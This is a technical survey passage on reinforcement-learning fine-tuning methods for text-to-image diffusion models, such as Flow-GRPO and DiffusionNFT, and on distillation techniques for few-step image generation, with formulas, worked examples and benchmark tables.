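A_i = ( r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G) ) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Suppose four images score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.224, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The group's average replaces DDPO's running average for each prompt, so training doesn't depend on repeated prompts.

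If all four images score the same, every advantage is zero and the group gives no reward signal. Rewards of 0.92, 0.94, 0.96 and 0.98 produce the same advantages as the example above, even though the differences might only be errors in the reward model. According to *CANDOR* (2026), the released Flow-GRPO code avoids this by dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch. However, in *TempFlow-GRPO*, He, Fu and colleagues (2025) got higher PickScores from Flow-GRPO when they divided by each group's own standard deviation.

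One training iteration goes as follows:

1. The current model generates 24 images for each of 48 prompts, using the SDE sampler with 10 steps.
2. The reward function scores the 1,152 finished images.
3. The program converts the scores into advantages and gives every step of an image the same advantage.
4. It recomputes the step probabilities with the latest weights and updates a LoRA correction to increase DDPO's clipped objective minus β times the KL divergence above, averaged over images and steps.
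5. It discards the images and starts again.

After training, the model generates images with an ODE in the usual 40 steps. The ten-step SDE images used in training have shifted colours and blurred details, but comparing them within a group still works because they all share these defects. Cutting the sampling steps during training from 40 to 10 made training more than four times as fast and did not lower the final reward. With five steps, training was sometimes slower than with ten.

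The noise level, a, also affects training. When Liu and colleagues trained for text rendering with a = 0.1, the images in a group varied too little and the reward rose slowly. Training sped up as they raised a to 0.7, but raising it to 1.0 didn't help further. With much more noise, the images became so poor that they all scored zero and training failed.

### Results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium

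Two of the three rewards were calculated by rules. For GenEval, an object detector checks the image, and a wrong count earns partial credit, so an image with three giraffes instead of four scores 0.75. For text, the reward falls with each letter that needs correcting, so a sign that reads "BAKRY" instead of "BAKERY" scores 0.83. The third reward was PickScore.

| Test | Base model | Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
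| GenEval, overall | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| GenEval, counting | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| GenEval, position | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| GenEval, two objects with different colours | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Text accuracy | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| GenEval on 20 kinds of object not seen in training | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Counting five or six objects after training on two to four | 0.13 | 0.48 |

The last two rows show that the model did more than memorise its training prompts, although it still fails about half the time when asked for five or six objects. The GenEval model also improved on T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark with different objects and relationships. Its score for two-dimensional spatial relations rose from 0.29 to 0.54, but its score for textures fell slightly.

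Liu and colleagues compared Flow-GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on the best image in each group, with reward-weighted regression, and with DPO on the best and worst images. Flow-GRPO beat all three. DPO came second, provided its image pairs came from a recently updated model.

### How much the base model could already do

A higher score can mean that the model produces correct images more often, or that it can draw things it couldn't before. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, separated the two by generating 32 images per GenEval prompt with both the base model and the public Flow-GRPO model. They counted an image as correct only if every object count was exact, which is stricter than GenEval's rule.

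The base model produced at least one correct image in 32 attempts for 347 of the 353 prompts on single objects, pairs of objects, counting and colours. One image from the tuned model was about as likely to be correct as the best of 4 to 10 images from the base model. On these prompts, training mostly made the model succeed more often at tasks it could already do.

On spatial relations, the base model placed objects correctly in 16% of images and produced no correct image for 31 of the 100 prompts. The tuned model was correct 93% of the time on those 31 prompts, about the same rate as on the other 69. Using the GenEval judge to pick the best of eight base-model images recovered 41% of the gain from tuning on spatial relations, compared with 90% on all the other skills together.

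Zhang and Liu attribute the failures to a common cause. The base model could often draw both objects, but words such as "left of" had little effect on its images. The model learned to follow those words from correct images for some training prompts, and this carried over to prompts on which it had never succeeded. Relations also made up 41% of the sampled training prompts, so the training signal for them was strong. In Zhang and Liu's own training runs, previously unsolvable relation prompts began to succeed only after 44,000 to 78,000 images of spatial relations, first with objects from the training prompts and later with new ones. This fits their explanation but doesn't rule out others.

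### Training without the KL penalty

Liu and colleagues repeated all three runs with β = 0. They measured each run's task score on that task's test prompts, and its image quality on DrawBench, a separate set of varied prompts. DeQA is a multimodal language model trained to rate technical image quality, including distortion and damaged texture.

| Training reward | KL penalty | Task score | DeQA | ImageReward |
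|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| Text accuracy | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| Text accuracy | No | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.3 | 4.22 | 1.28 |
| PickScore | No | 23.4 | 4.16 | 1.24 |

The GenEval score does not show the damage. An object detector can recognise four giraffes in an ugly picture, so training on this reward does not preserve the quality of the rest of the image. PickScore does reward appearance, and quality held up without the penalty. But the images converged on a single style, and different seeds gave nearly identical pictures for the same prompt. None of the scores in the table detects this, and Liu and colleagues did not measure variety, so the evidence is a set of sample images.

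With the KL penalty, the model reached almost the same task scores as without it, but took longer. Liu and colleagues conclude that the penalty has an effect beyond that of stopping training early, though they still saw occasional reward hacking on some prompts. These results don't establish whether a KL penalty prevents over-optimisation in general.

The penalty can also preserve behaviour that lowers the reward. Given "a purple bear", the base model draws a purple toy, which GenEval marks as wrong because its detector labels the toy a teddy bear. Zhang and Liu found that the model trained with the penalty kept drawing the toy. The model trained without it drew a bear that the detector accepted, but in the same pale style each time.

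### Giving each step its own credit

Flow-GRPO gives every denoising step the same advantage, as DDPO does. He et al. tested how much each step matters by adding noise at one step and running the ODE sampler everywhere else. PickScore varied most when the noise was added in the first few steps and barely varied when it was added in the last few. Flow-GRPO's gradient, however, gives more weight to later steps. With equal step sizes, its scale is proportional to √((1 − t)/t), so a late step at t = 0.1 gets nine times the weight of an early one at t = 0.9.

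TempFlow-GRPO corrects this by multiplying each step's loss by its noise level, σ_t√Δ, which gives equal steps equal weight. It also turns the one-step test into a training method. The ODE sampler runs from each of four starting noises to a chosen step, splits into six branches with different random noise, and finishes each branch without further noise. The reward model scores only the finished images. Branches from the same starting noise differ only in the random noise added at the chosen step, so comparing their rewards shows which noise was better there.

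TempFlow-GRPO reached 0.95 on GenEval in about 2,000 updates, compared with about 5,600 for Flow-GRPO, and reached 0.97 after 3,800. These counts probably overstate the speedup because every branch needs extra sampling, but TempFlow-GRPO also scored higher on PickScore for the same GPU time. Much of the improvement came from reweighting, the simplest change. After 1,200 updates, reweighting alone had raised GenEval from 0.82 to 0.92, while branching added about five points and grouping by starting noise added about two.

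### Cutting the cost of sampling and training

*MixGRPO* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of denoising steps that need training. It uses the SDE sampler and applies the policy-gradient update only within a window of four steps, and it uses the ODE sampler elsewhere. The window starts at the noisy end and moves one step towards the clean image every 25 training iterations, so the model learns layout before detail.

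The main comparison is with DanceGRPO, a method similar to Flow-GRPO that trains on a random selection of steps. Both methods tuned FLUX.1-dev and used 25 sampling steps, except in the Flash versions.

| Method | Steps trained | Seconds per iteration | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | – | 0.313 | 1.088 |
| DanceGRPO | 14 | 291 | 0.356 | 1.436 |
| DanceGRPO | 4 | 150 | 0.334 | 1.335 |
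| MixGRPO | 4 | 149 | 0.369 | 1.645 |
| MixGRPO-Flash, moving window | 4 | 112 | 0.358 | 1.528 |
| MixGRPO-Flash, fixed window | 4 | 83 | 0.357 | 1.624 |

DanceGRPO runs just as fast when it trains on only four steps, but its scores drop. The time saved therefore comes from training fewer steps, while the window keeps the results good. The Flash versions save more time by using a faster ODE solver after the window. If they used it before the window, the solver's errors would grow once noise was added, and the images would be too poor to score reliably.

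The table reports the same scores that the models were trained on. In a fairer test, Li and colleagues trained on HPSv2.1 alone and measured ImageReward. MixGRPO scored 1.396 and DanceGRPO scored 1.141. They acknowledge that reward hacking still appears late in training.

MixGRPO also adopts a different way of adding noise. Flow-GRPO's formula is exact only for tiny steps, and with ten steps it adds too much noise. If the steps are equal and a = 0.7, an image that moves from t = 0.2 to t = 0.1 has about 31% more noise than it should, even if the network's prediction is perfect. The reward model then scores grainy pictures. *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching* (2025) solves this by replacing part of the predicted noise with fresh noise while keeping the total at the correct level. In MixGRPO, switching to this method raised ImageReward only from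 1.629 to 1.645.

### Clipping that works in only one direction

Clipping should limit updates towards good images and away from bad ones equally. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, found that in Flow-GRPO it limits only the second kind. Let d = μ_θ − μ_old be the change in a step's mean since the model generated the images, s = σ_t√Δ the step's spread and ε the noise drawn at that step. The logarithm of the probability ratio is then

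log ρ_t = (ε · d)/s − ‖d‖²/(2s²)

The first term averages zero and the second is always negative, so a typical ratio is below 1. Ratios for high-scoring images rarely reach the upper limit, while those for low-scoring images cross the lower one more easily. Dividing by s also makes the ratios vary much more at late steps, where there is little noise. In Wang and colleagues' measurements, many ratios fell below the lower limit at the final step, but none exceeded the upper limit at any step, so the upper limit never restrained the model from moving further towards high-scoring images.

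GRPO-Guard removes the negative term from log ρ_t and multiplies the rest by s, which leaves log ρ_t = ε · d. It also divides each step's loss by Δ. With both changes, gradient size varied about 2.5-fold across steps instead of 20-fold.

Wang and colleagues tested GRPO-Guard without a KL penalty. When they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render text, Flow-GRPO reached a text accuracy of 0.94 but lowered ImageReward from 1.06 to 0.82, while GRPO-Guard reached 0.93 and kept ImageReward at 1.06. Training on GenEval lowered ImageReward with both methods, to 0.85 for Flow-GRPO and 0.87 for GRPO-Guard. In Liu and colleagues' GenEval run with the KL penalty, ImageReward rose above the base model's, so better clipping does not fully replace the penalty. Wang and colleagues also found that TempFlow-GRPO's reweighting, tested on text without a penalty, raised the reward faster but made image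 quality collapse much sooner.

*Flow-DPPO* (Ping, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that even a corrected ratio is a poor measure of how far the model has moved, because it depends on the random noise drawn at one step. The method instead uses the exact KL divergence between the old and new steps, ‖d‖²/(2s²), which needs no extra network passes. It blocks an update only if the update would move the model further from the old one and the divergence already exceeds a threshold. Ping and colleagues report that training stayed stable when they reused each batch of images several times, whereas ratio clipping gave worse results. Reusing images reduces computation because generating new ones is one of the most computationally demanding parts of each iteration.

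## DiffusionNFT: reinforcement learning with the pretraining loss

Flow-GRPO and its variants train on the sampler's individual denoising steps. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) raises three objections. First, a policy gradient adjusts each step separately, and its loss doesn't require the steps to remain the reverse of any noising process. The model could become a chain of Gaussian steps that happens to end in high-scoring images. Second, training is limited to simple SDE samplers and can't use faster ODE solvers. Third, training a guided sampler means optimising the predictions with and without the prompt at once.

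Diffusion negative-aware fine-tuning (DiffusionNFT) avoids step probabilities by reusing the velocity loss from pretraining. The experiments measure rewards and speed, so they provide little evidence about whether the first objection matters in practice.

### Finished images and fresh noise

One training iteration goes as follows:

1. The old model, a slightly delayed copy of the model in training, generates groups of images as in Flow-GRPO. Any sampler will do, and Zheng and colleagues mostly used an ODE solver without guidance.
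2. The reward function scores the finished images, and the program converts each score R into a number between 0 and 1:

   r = ½ + ½ clip( (R − group average)/Z, −1, 1 )

Here Z sets the scale and can be the standard deviation of the rewards. An average image gets r = 0.5.
3. The program discards the intermediate images, mixes each finished image with fresh noise, and trains the network on the result with the loss below.
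4. The old model's weights move part of the way towards the new ones.

### Two velocities from one network

Suppose r is the probability that an image counts as good. The old model's images then form a good population and a bad one, each with its own ideal velocity at a noisy image x_t. The old velocity is a weighted average of the two:

v_old = α v_good + (1 − α) v_bad

where α is the chance that x_t came from a good image. The step from v_old to v_good therefore points in the same direction as the step from v_bad to v_old. Zheng and colleagues define the direction of improvement as

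Δ = α (v_good − v_old) = (1 − α)(v_old − v_bad)

Instead of training a separate network for each population, they build two velocities from the one network v_θ, with a mixing coefficient b:

v_θ⁺ = (1 − b) v_old + b v_θ

v_θ⁻ = (1 + b) v_old − b v_θ

These implicit velocities lie at equal distances on opposite sides of v_old. The loss fits v_θ⁺ to good images and v_θ⁻ to bad ones:

L = E[ r ‖v_θ⁺ − (ε − x_0)‖² + (1 − r) ‖v_θ⁻ − (ε − x_0)‖² ]

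With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the optimum is v_θ = v_old + (2/b)Δ.

A one-dimensional example shows how the same velocity can minimise both terms of the loss. Suppose the old velocity is 1 and b = 0.5. A good sample (r = 1) has a target of 2, so its term is minimised when 0.5 + 0.5v_θ = 2, which gives v_θ = 3. A bad sample (r = 0) has a target of 0, so its term is minimised when 1.5 − 0.5v_θ = 0, which also gives v_θ = 3. The formula gives the same value, with α = 0.5 and Δ = 0.5. The new velocity goes beyond the good sample's target because b is less than 1. It would be 2 with b = 1, and 11 with b = 0.1, another value that Zheng and colleagues used. A smaller b makes the reward rise faster but training less stable.

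Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DiffusionART*, show that the loss is equivalent to regression towards a single target:

v_target = v_old + ((2r − 1)/b) [ (ε − x_0) − v_old ]

Reinforce Adjoint Matching uses a target of nearly the same form, but anchors it to the frozen reference model. DiffusionNFT's anchor moves during training, so it limits how fast the model changes but not how far it ends up from the base model.

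### Results from different starting points

Zheng and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with DiffusionNFT, which raised its GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.98 within about 1,000 iterations. Flow-GRPO took more than 5,000 iterations to reach 0.95. Across four rewards, DiffusionNFT ran 3 to 25 times as fast as Flow-GRPO.

The GenEval runs started from different points. The base model scores 0.24 without guidance and 0.63 with it, and the Flow-GRPO run used guidance. The rise from 0.24 therefore includes improvement that guidance would have provided without any training. Zheng and colleagues also ran both methods from the base model without guidance:

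| Training reward | Method | Iterations | GenEval | Text accuracy | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Base model, no guidance | – | 0.24 | 0.12 | 20.5 | −0.58 |
| None | Base model, guidance | – | 0.63 | 0.59 | 22.3 | 0.85 |
| GenEval | Flow-GRPO | 4,000 | 0.97 | 0.30 | 21.8 | 0.74 |
| GenEval | DiffusionNFT | 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 21.9 | 0.68 |
| Text accuracy | Flow-GRPO | 1,000 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 21.9 | 0.31 |
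| Text accuracy | DiffusionNFT | 150 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 21.6 | 0.37 |
| PickScore | Flow-GRPO | 4,000 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 23.6 | 1.17 |
| PickScore | DiffusionNFT | 2,000 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 24.0 | 1.29 |

(For the models trained on text, every score except text accuracy comes from images made with guidance.)

When they start from the same point, the two methods reach similar rewards, but DiffusionNFT needs only a half to about a seventh as many iterations. They also have similar side effects. After training on GenEval, both models score lower on ImageReward and much lower on text accuracy than the untrained model with guidance.

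Training on several rewards avoided most of this damage. One model was trained in stages on five rewards for about 1,700 iterations. Without guidance, it reached 0.94 on GenEval and 0.91 on text accuracy, and its score on ImageReward, which it was not trained on, rose to 1.49.

*Lens* and *SeFi-Image* have since used DiffusionNFT for reinforcement learning on their own image models. *GuidanceNFT* (2026) adapts it to models that keep guidance, and *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) to few-step generators.

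### Why good images alone are not enough

When Zheng and colleagues removed the loss on bad images, the reward collapsed almost immediately. In theory, the good images alone should be enough, because they already give the direction Δ. Zheng and colleagues contrast this collapse with language models, where training only on good outputs is a strong baseline.

Wan and colleagues found that training only on bad images also fails, and they suggest why. The theory assumes that v_old is the average velocity target of the old model's own images, but a real network's velocity differs from this average by some gap e. Training on good images therefore pulls the velocity towards the average as well as along Δ, while training on bad images pushes it away from the average.

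In the one-dimensional example, suppose the old model predicts 1.2 instead of the true average, 1, so e = −0.2. The good and bad samples should each contribute a push of 0.5. They contribute 0.4 and 0.6 instead, which still add up to the correct total of 1.0. The errors cancel exactly only because good and bad samples are equally common at this point. In general, an error of (2q − 1)e remains, where q is the average value of r among the images that could have produced x_t. This error tends to grow as the noise decreases, because it is easier to tell from a clearer image whether the finished one will be good.

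The old model's delay keeps this remaining error in check. After each iteration, the program updates the old weights by

θ_old ← η θ_old + (1 − η) θ

When η = 0, the old model is always identical to the latest one, and training starts fast but collapses, while η = 0.9 makes training stable but slow. Zheng and colleagues gradually raised η to 0.5 for most rewards, but training on text accuracy was unstable until they let η rise as high as 0.999.

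The delayed model both generates the training images and anchors the target. To separate these effects, Wan and colleagues kept the delayed model's images but replaced v_old in the target with the current velocity. Training still collapsed, so the anchor provides the stability. They also found that settings tuned for GenEval could cause collapse on FLUX. DiffusionNFT avoids step probabilities, but it needs a delay schedule that may not transfer to another reward or model.

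### Advantage-weighted matching

Xue and colleagues, who showed that DDPO in effect trains on noisy targets, proposed a simpler way to use clean ones. Their method, advantage-weighted matching (AWM), multiplies the pretraining loss on each generated image by that image's advantage A:

L = E[ A ‖v_θ − (ε − x_0)‖² + β ‖v_θ − v_ref‖² ]

The loss falls as the prediction approaches the image's velocity if A is positive, and as it moves away if A is negative. When v_θ = v_old and A is proportional to 2r − 1, the update has the same direction as DiffusionNFT's. The updates differ once the model has moved, because DiffusionNFT's loss on a bad image has a minimum (at 3 in the example), whereas AWM's first term keeps falling as the velocity moves further away. AWM therefore relies on its penalty to limit the movement. In the main experiments, v_ref is a moving average of the model being trained, much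 like DiffusionNFT's old model.

Xue and colleagues first followed Flow-GRPO's sampling set-up, including guidance, and kept the base model as the reference. With these settings, AWM reached Flow-GRPO's GenEval score of 0.95 in an eighth of the GPU time. Later they dropped guidance, used a more accurate SDE solver with fewer steps and let the reference model change during training, among other changes. The speed advantage rose to 16.5 times and the final score to 0.985. For PickScore, the speed advantage rose from 10 to 35 times. The larger figures therefore combine the effect of the new loss with that of better settings. On FLUX, AWM was 8.5 times as fast for text and 6.8 times as fast for PickScore.

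Training on finished images also lets developers use any sampler. AWM achieved similar rewards with ODE and SDE samplers, while DiffusionNFT did better with ODE samplers, especially on PickScore, which is sensitive to leftover noise. *Flow-Factory* (2026), a software framework that includes both methods, lets developers set the sampler and the training noise levels separately.

### Finite difference flow optimisation

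Policy-gradient updates follow the random noise drawn at each step, most of which is unrelated to the reward. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (McAllister, Aittala and colleagues, 2026) replaces this noise with the difference between two finished images.

Their method generates a pair of images from the same starting noise, with a little randomness along the way. The two usually share a layout but differ in details. Let Δx be the second image minus the first, and ΔR the difference in their rewards. The product ΔR Δx always points from the worse image towards the better one. Training shifts the velocity at every step of both paths by an amount proportional to

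−ΔR Δx / ‖Δx‖²

with a minus sign because the sampler subtracts the velocity. If the images differ mainly in a hand, the update mainly concerns the hand. This assumes that a change made to a noisy image will carry through to the finished one, which is plausible for diffusion models but not guaranteed.

McAllister and colleagues changed Flow-GRPO into their method one part at a time. The reward combined PickScore with a vision-language model's judgement of whether the image matched its prompt. The table gives prompt agreement on a separate benchmark, OneIG-Bench.

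| Version | After 200 epochs | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | 71.1 | 79.6 |
| With a more accurate stochastic sampler | 76.7 | 82.9 |
| With the image-difference update as well | 82.1 | 83.1 |
| Full method, with shared starting noise and more prompts | 82.1 | 84.3 |
| Full method, using the reward's true gradient | 81.5 | 83.7 |
| True gradient sent back through the sampler | 66.7 | 68.8 |

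The better sampler alone accounts for about half of the early improvement and most of the increase in the highest score. The image difference works as well as the reward model's gradient, though it needs only two scores.

The full method reached a given reward 19 times as fast as Flow-GRPO when both used 40 sampling steps, and 5 times as fast when both used 10. The 10-step comparison is fairer because Flow-GRPO normally trains with 10 steps. The method still needs a stochastic sampler, clipping and storage for every intermediate image, so its advantage comes from less noisy updates, not lower memory use.

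DiffusionNFT is efficient enough to learn directly from a person. One of the researchers compared 3,200 pairs of new images in about four hours, and the sample images improved over 50 rounds of training. D3PO needed about 40,000 comparisons, although the two experiments differ too much to compare directly.

Wan and colleagues use a similar update in DiffusionART, their alternative to DiffusionNFT. The method calculates the covariance between reward and image within each prompt's group, which for a group of two has the same direction as ΔR Δx. On HunyuanVideo, a 13-billion-parameter video model, DiffusionART used about a twelfth of the GPU hours to reach the rewards that DiffusionNFT reached late in training.

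### How much the step probabilities matter

DiffusionNFT, AWM and finite difference flow optimisation each change several parts of Flow-GRPO at once. In a more controlled comparison, Choi and colleagues found that estimating probabilities from finished images made training faster. They estimate an image's log-probability as the negative of the pretraining loss. A plain policy gradient with this estimate raised the GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.95 in 90 GPU hours, about half the time DiffusionNFT took. DiffusionNFT's pair of implicit velocities is therefore not essential to its speed.

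Methods that use step probabilities can also reach a high final score. Flow-GRPO, which uses them, reached 0.97 on GenEval in Zheng and colleagues' comparison from equal starting points. The main benefit of training without step probabilities is speed, though part of the reported speed-up comes from dropping guidance and using better samplers.

Images can still lose variety and quality when training is faster. McAllister and colleagues compared their method, finite difference flow optimisation, with Flow-GRPO without a KL penalty and found that both had lost about the same amount of variety at a given reward. After about 500 epochs, Flow-GRPO began to produce grid patterns and sudden changes of style, which never appeared with finite difference flow optimisation. But the new method's images were best after about 200 epochs, and with much longer training they lost variety and became increasingly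 oversaturated.

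## Distribution matching distillation: generating in a few steps instead of dozens

Reinforcement learning changes which images a model produces, but the tuned model usually still needs dozens of sampling steps per image, each a full pass through a large network. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* that a public service repeats this computation millions of times, and that a large video model can take minutes per clip. Distillation reduces the number of steps to between one and four.

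### Why a model can't simply skip steps

At t = 1 the noisy image is pure noise and contains no information about the picture. The best velocity the network can predict there is ε minus the average of all training images for the prompt. A sampler that covers the whole distance in one step therefore computes

x_0 = ε − (ε − average image) = average image

and returns the same blur for every seed.

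To see the effect of taking more steps, suppose an "image" is a single number, either −1 or 1 with equal probability. The exact ODE carries positive noise to 1 and negative noise to −1. One step gives 0 for any noise. Two equal steps give tanh(ε), so a noise value of 0.5 ends at 0.46, which is still a mixture of the two valid images. The error occurs because the path bends. Geng, Deng and colleagues (2025) stress in *Mean Flows for One-step Generative Modeling* that the true flow bends too, so a better-trained network would not remove the error.

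Better ODE solvers allow sampling in fewer steps, but image quality drops when the steps are too few. *One-step Diffusion with Distribution Matching Distillation* (Yin, Gharbi and colleagues, 2023) reports an FID of 8.78 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with its usual sampling and 22.36 with four steps of an advanced solver.

*One-step Diffusion Models with f-Divergence Distribution Matching* (2025) divides distillation methods into two classes. Trajectory distillation teaches the student to follow the teacher's path, so that both turn the same noise into the same image. Distribution matching requires only that the student's images have the same distribution as the teacher's. In the toy example, a trajectory student must send 0.5 to 1, but a distribution-matching student could send it to −1, as long as half of its outputs are 1 and half are −1.

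### Halving the number of steps

The most direct way to learn the path is to run the whole teacher from some noise and train the student to jump to the result, but every training example then costs a full generation. Salimans and Ho (2022), in *Progressive Distillation for Fast Sampling of Diffusion Models*, shortened the jump. Their student starts as a copy of the teacher and learns to cover two teacher steps in one. On the straight noising line, with teacher steps of size Δ, its target is the mean of two velocities:

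v_target = ½ [ v_teacher(x_t, t) + v_teacher(x_{t−Δ}, t − Δ) ]

(Salimans and Ho wrote the target for a network that predicts the clean image, but the principle is the same.) The teacher and x_t completely determine this target, unlike the averaged target of pretraining, so the student can make a sharp prediction.

The student then becomes the teacher for the next round, so four rounds reduce a 64-step model to 32, 16, 8 and then 4 steps. Each training example needs only two teacher steps, however many steps the original model took.

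On CIFAR-10, Salimans and Ho started from 8,192 steps and reached an FID of 2.57 at eight steps, 3.00 at four, 4.51 at two and 9.12 at one. An undistilled model they cite for comparison scored 13.36 at ten steps and 4.16 at 100 with DDIM, a common ODE sampler. Distilling down to four steps took no more computation than training the original model. The sharp loss of quality in the last two rounds is typical of the method, and each student also inherits the errors of the one before it.

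### One endpoint for the whole path

Song, Dhariwal and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency Models*, trained a network f to jump from any point on a path straight to its clean end. For any two points x_t and x_s on the same path, it should satisfy

f(x_t, t) = f(x_s, s) = x_0

At the clean end this becomes f(x_0, 0) = x_0, the boundary condition. Without it, a network that returned a grey square for every input would be perfectly consistent. One way to build the condition into the network is

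f_θ(x_t, t) = x_t − t · F_θ(x_t, t)

because the second term vanishes at t = 0.

Each training step adds noise to a real image to get x_t, and the teacher takes one small denoising step to x_{t−Δ}. The loss is the distance between f_θ(x_t, t) and f_θ⁻(x_{t−Δ}, t − Δ), where θ⁻ is a running average of the student's weights. At low noise levels, the boundary condition makes the target almost exact, and training gradually extends this accuracy to higher noise levels.

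A consistency model can generate an image in one pass. It can also add fresh noise to the result and denoise it again, which takes longer but improves quality. Song and colleagues report that a second pass lowers FID from 6.20 to 4.70 on ImageNet at 64 pixels, and from 3.55 to 2.93 on CIFAR-10.

Training is difficult because a finite teacher step introduces an error, and shrinking the step to zero turns the condition into df/dt = 0 along the path, which *FACM* (2025) describes as an unstable training objective.

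### Learning the average velocity

Geng and colleagues' MeanFlow lets the student jump between any two times s < t. Its network predicts the average velocity over the interval:

u(x_t, s, t) = 1/(t − s) · ∫ v(x_τ, τ) dτ, with τ from s to t

The jump x_s = x_t − (t − s)u is then exact for any length. In the toy example, a path that starts at 0.5 has an initial velocity of 0.5, which leads the sampler towards the average, 0. But the path ends at 1, so its average velocity is −0.5, and a single step at that velocity gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

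Computing the integral would mean running the whole path. Geng and colleagues avoid this by multiplying both sides by t − s and differentiating with respect to t, which gives

u = v − (t − s) du/dt

The right-hand side contains only the velocity at one point and the derivative of the network's output along the path. The pretraining target ε − x_0 can replace v, and standard software can calculate the derivative. This calculation added less than 20% to the training time. If s = 0, u is the F in the consistency formula above, so consistency models are the special case in which every jump ends at the clean image.

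MeanFlow doesn't need a teacher. Trained from scratch on ImageNet at 256 pixels, it reached an FID of 3.43 with one pass. It is therefore both a way to pretrain a fast model and an alternative to distillation.

### Absorbing guidance into the student

Guidance needs a second network pass at every step. *On Distillation of Guided Diffusion Models* (2022) removes this extra pass by training a student to match the combined prediction of both passes, then uses progressive distillation to reduce the number of steps. The student takes the guidance strength as an input, so users can still adjust it.

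Many later students work at a single guidance strength, which the developer chooses before training. *Simple and Fast Distillation of Diffusion Models* (2024) found that stronger guidance makes the paths more complex and therefore harder to distil. Its solution is to distil the model without guidance and apply guidance during sampling, which keeps the choice open but brings back the second pass. MeanFlow builds guidance into its training target by replacing ε − x_0 with

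(1 + w)(ε − x_0) − w · u_θ(x_t, t, t | no prompt)

so the finished model produces guided images in a single pass.

### The gradient of distribution matching

A trajectory student has to reproduce a complicated mapping from noise to images with far less computation than the teacher uses. Yin and colleagues' distribution matching distillation (DMD) drops that requirement. Let G_θ(z) be the image that the student makes from noise z, p_fake the distribution of such images, and p_real the distribution that the teacher has learned. DMD minimises

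KL(p_fake ‖ p_real) = E_z[ log p_fake(G_θ(z)) − log p_real(G_θ(z)) ]

Neither probability is computable, but training needs only the gradient. A change in the weights moves each image, and it also changes the function p_fake. The second effect averages to zero because the probabilities must still sum to one. That leaves

∇_θ KL = E_z[ (∂G_θ/∂θ)ᵀ ( s_fake(x) − s_real(x) ) ], with x = G_θ(z)

where the score s(x) = ∇ log p(x) points towards likelier images.

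Suppose the real and generated distributions are Gaussians with variance 1, and their means are 0 and 1. The score of such a Gaussian is its mean minus x, so s_real = −x and s_fake = 1 − x. The difference s_fake − s_real is 1 everywhere. Gradient descent subtracts this difference, scaled by the learning rate, from every generated sample, so the whole distribution shifts towards 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the mean falls to 0.9, the difference shrinks to 0.9, and the mean continues towards 0 in ever smaller steps. The fake score keeps the samples spread out, because the real score alone would pull each one towards 0 in proportion to its distance and squeeze them all into one point.

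For real images, a diffusion model can supply both scores, provided that the program first adds noise to the generated images. The noise also makes the two distributions overlap, whereas clean generated images may lie where the teacher's score is meaningless. If x̂_real and x̂_fake are the two networks' predictions of the clean image behind x_t, then

s_fake(x_t) − s_real(x_t) = (1 − t)( x̂_fake − x̂_real ) / t²

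The update therefore moves a generated image away from x̂_fake and towards x̂_real.

Training uses three networks, all of which start from the teacher's weights. One iteration goes as follows:

1. The student turns fresh noise into images in one pass.
2. The program adds a random amount of noise to them, and the frozen teacher and the fake-score network each predict the clean images. The difference updates the student.
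3. The fake-score network trains on the student's images with the ordinary denoising loss, so that it keeps up with the student.

If the teacher uses guidance, Yin and colleagues take x̂_real from its guided prediction and leave x̂_fake unchanged.

The method also needed a regression loss, which compares the student's image with the one the teacher made from the same noise. On ImageNet at 64 pixels, FID was 2.62 with both losses, 5.61 without the regression loss and 9.21 without distribution matching. Without regression, the student tended to lose whole categories of image, and the toy example shows why. If the student produces only 1, it has twice the teacher's density there, but doubling a density doesn't change its score. So at low noise the two scores agree, and nothing pushes any sample towards −1. The scores differ only at high noise, where the two values blur together.

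The one-step student distilled from Stable Diffusion 1.5 took 0.09 seconds per image, compared with the teacher's 2.59. Its FID was worse, at 11.49 compared with 8.78.

### Training against a discriminator

Adversarial distillation matches distributions with a discriminator D, a network that learns to give real images high scores and generated images low ones. In the common hinge version, D is trained to minimise

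E[ max(0, 1 − D(real image)) ] + E[ max(0, 1 + D(generated image)) ]

while the student minimises −E[D(generated image)]. *NitroFusion* (2024) explains the appeal of this loss for few-step models. Squared error rewards a blurry average, which a discriminator can easily recognise as fake.

In *Adversarial Diffusion Distillation*, Sauer, Lorenz and colleagues (2023) combined this loss with a distillation loss from a frozen teacher. They report that the student matched SDXL in four steps and could also generate images in one. The student was released as SDXL-Turbo. *Structure-Semantic Co-optimized Latent Diffusion Model for Fast Visual Anagram Synthesis* (2026), which uses SDXL-Turbo, describes the discriminator's only trainable parts as small heads that take features from DINOv2, a frozen image-recognition network.

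DINOv2 works on pixels, so the program has to decode every compressed image before scoring it. According to *SDXL-Lightning* (2024), this is probably why SDXL-Turbo supports only 512-pixel images. *SDXL-Lightning* and *Fast High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (2024) instead take features from a diffusion model, which works directly on compressed images. These features mostly reflect layout at high noise levels and detail at low ones, so developers can use the noise level to choose which of the two the discriminator is more sensitive to.

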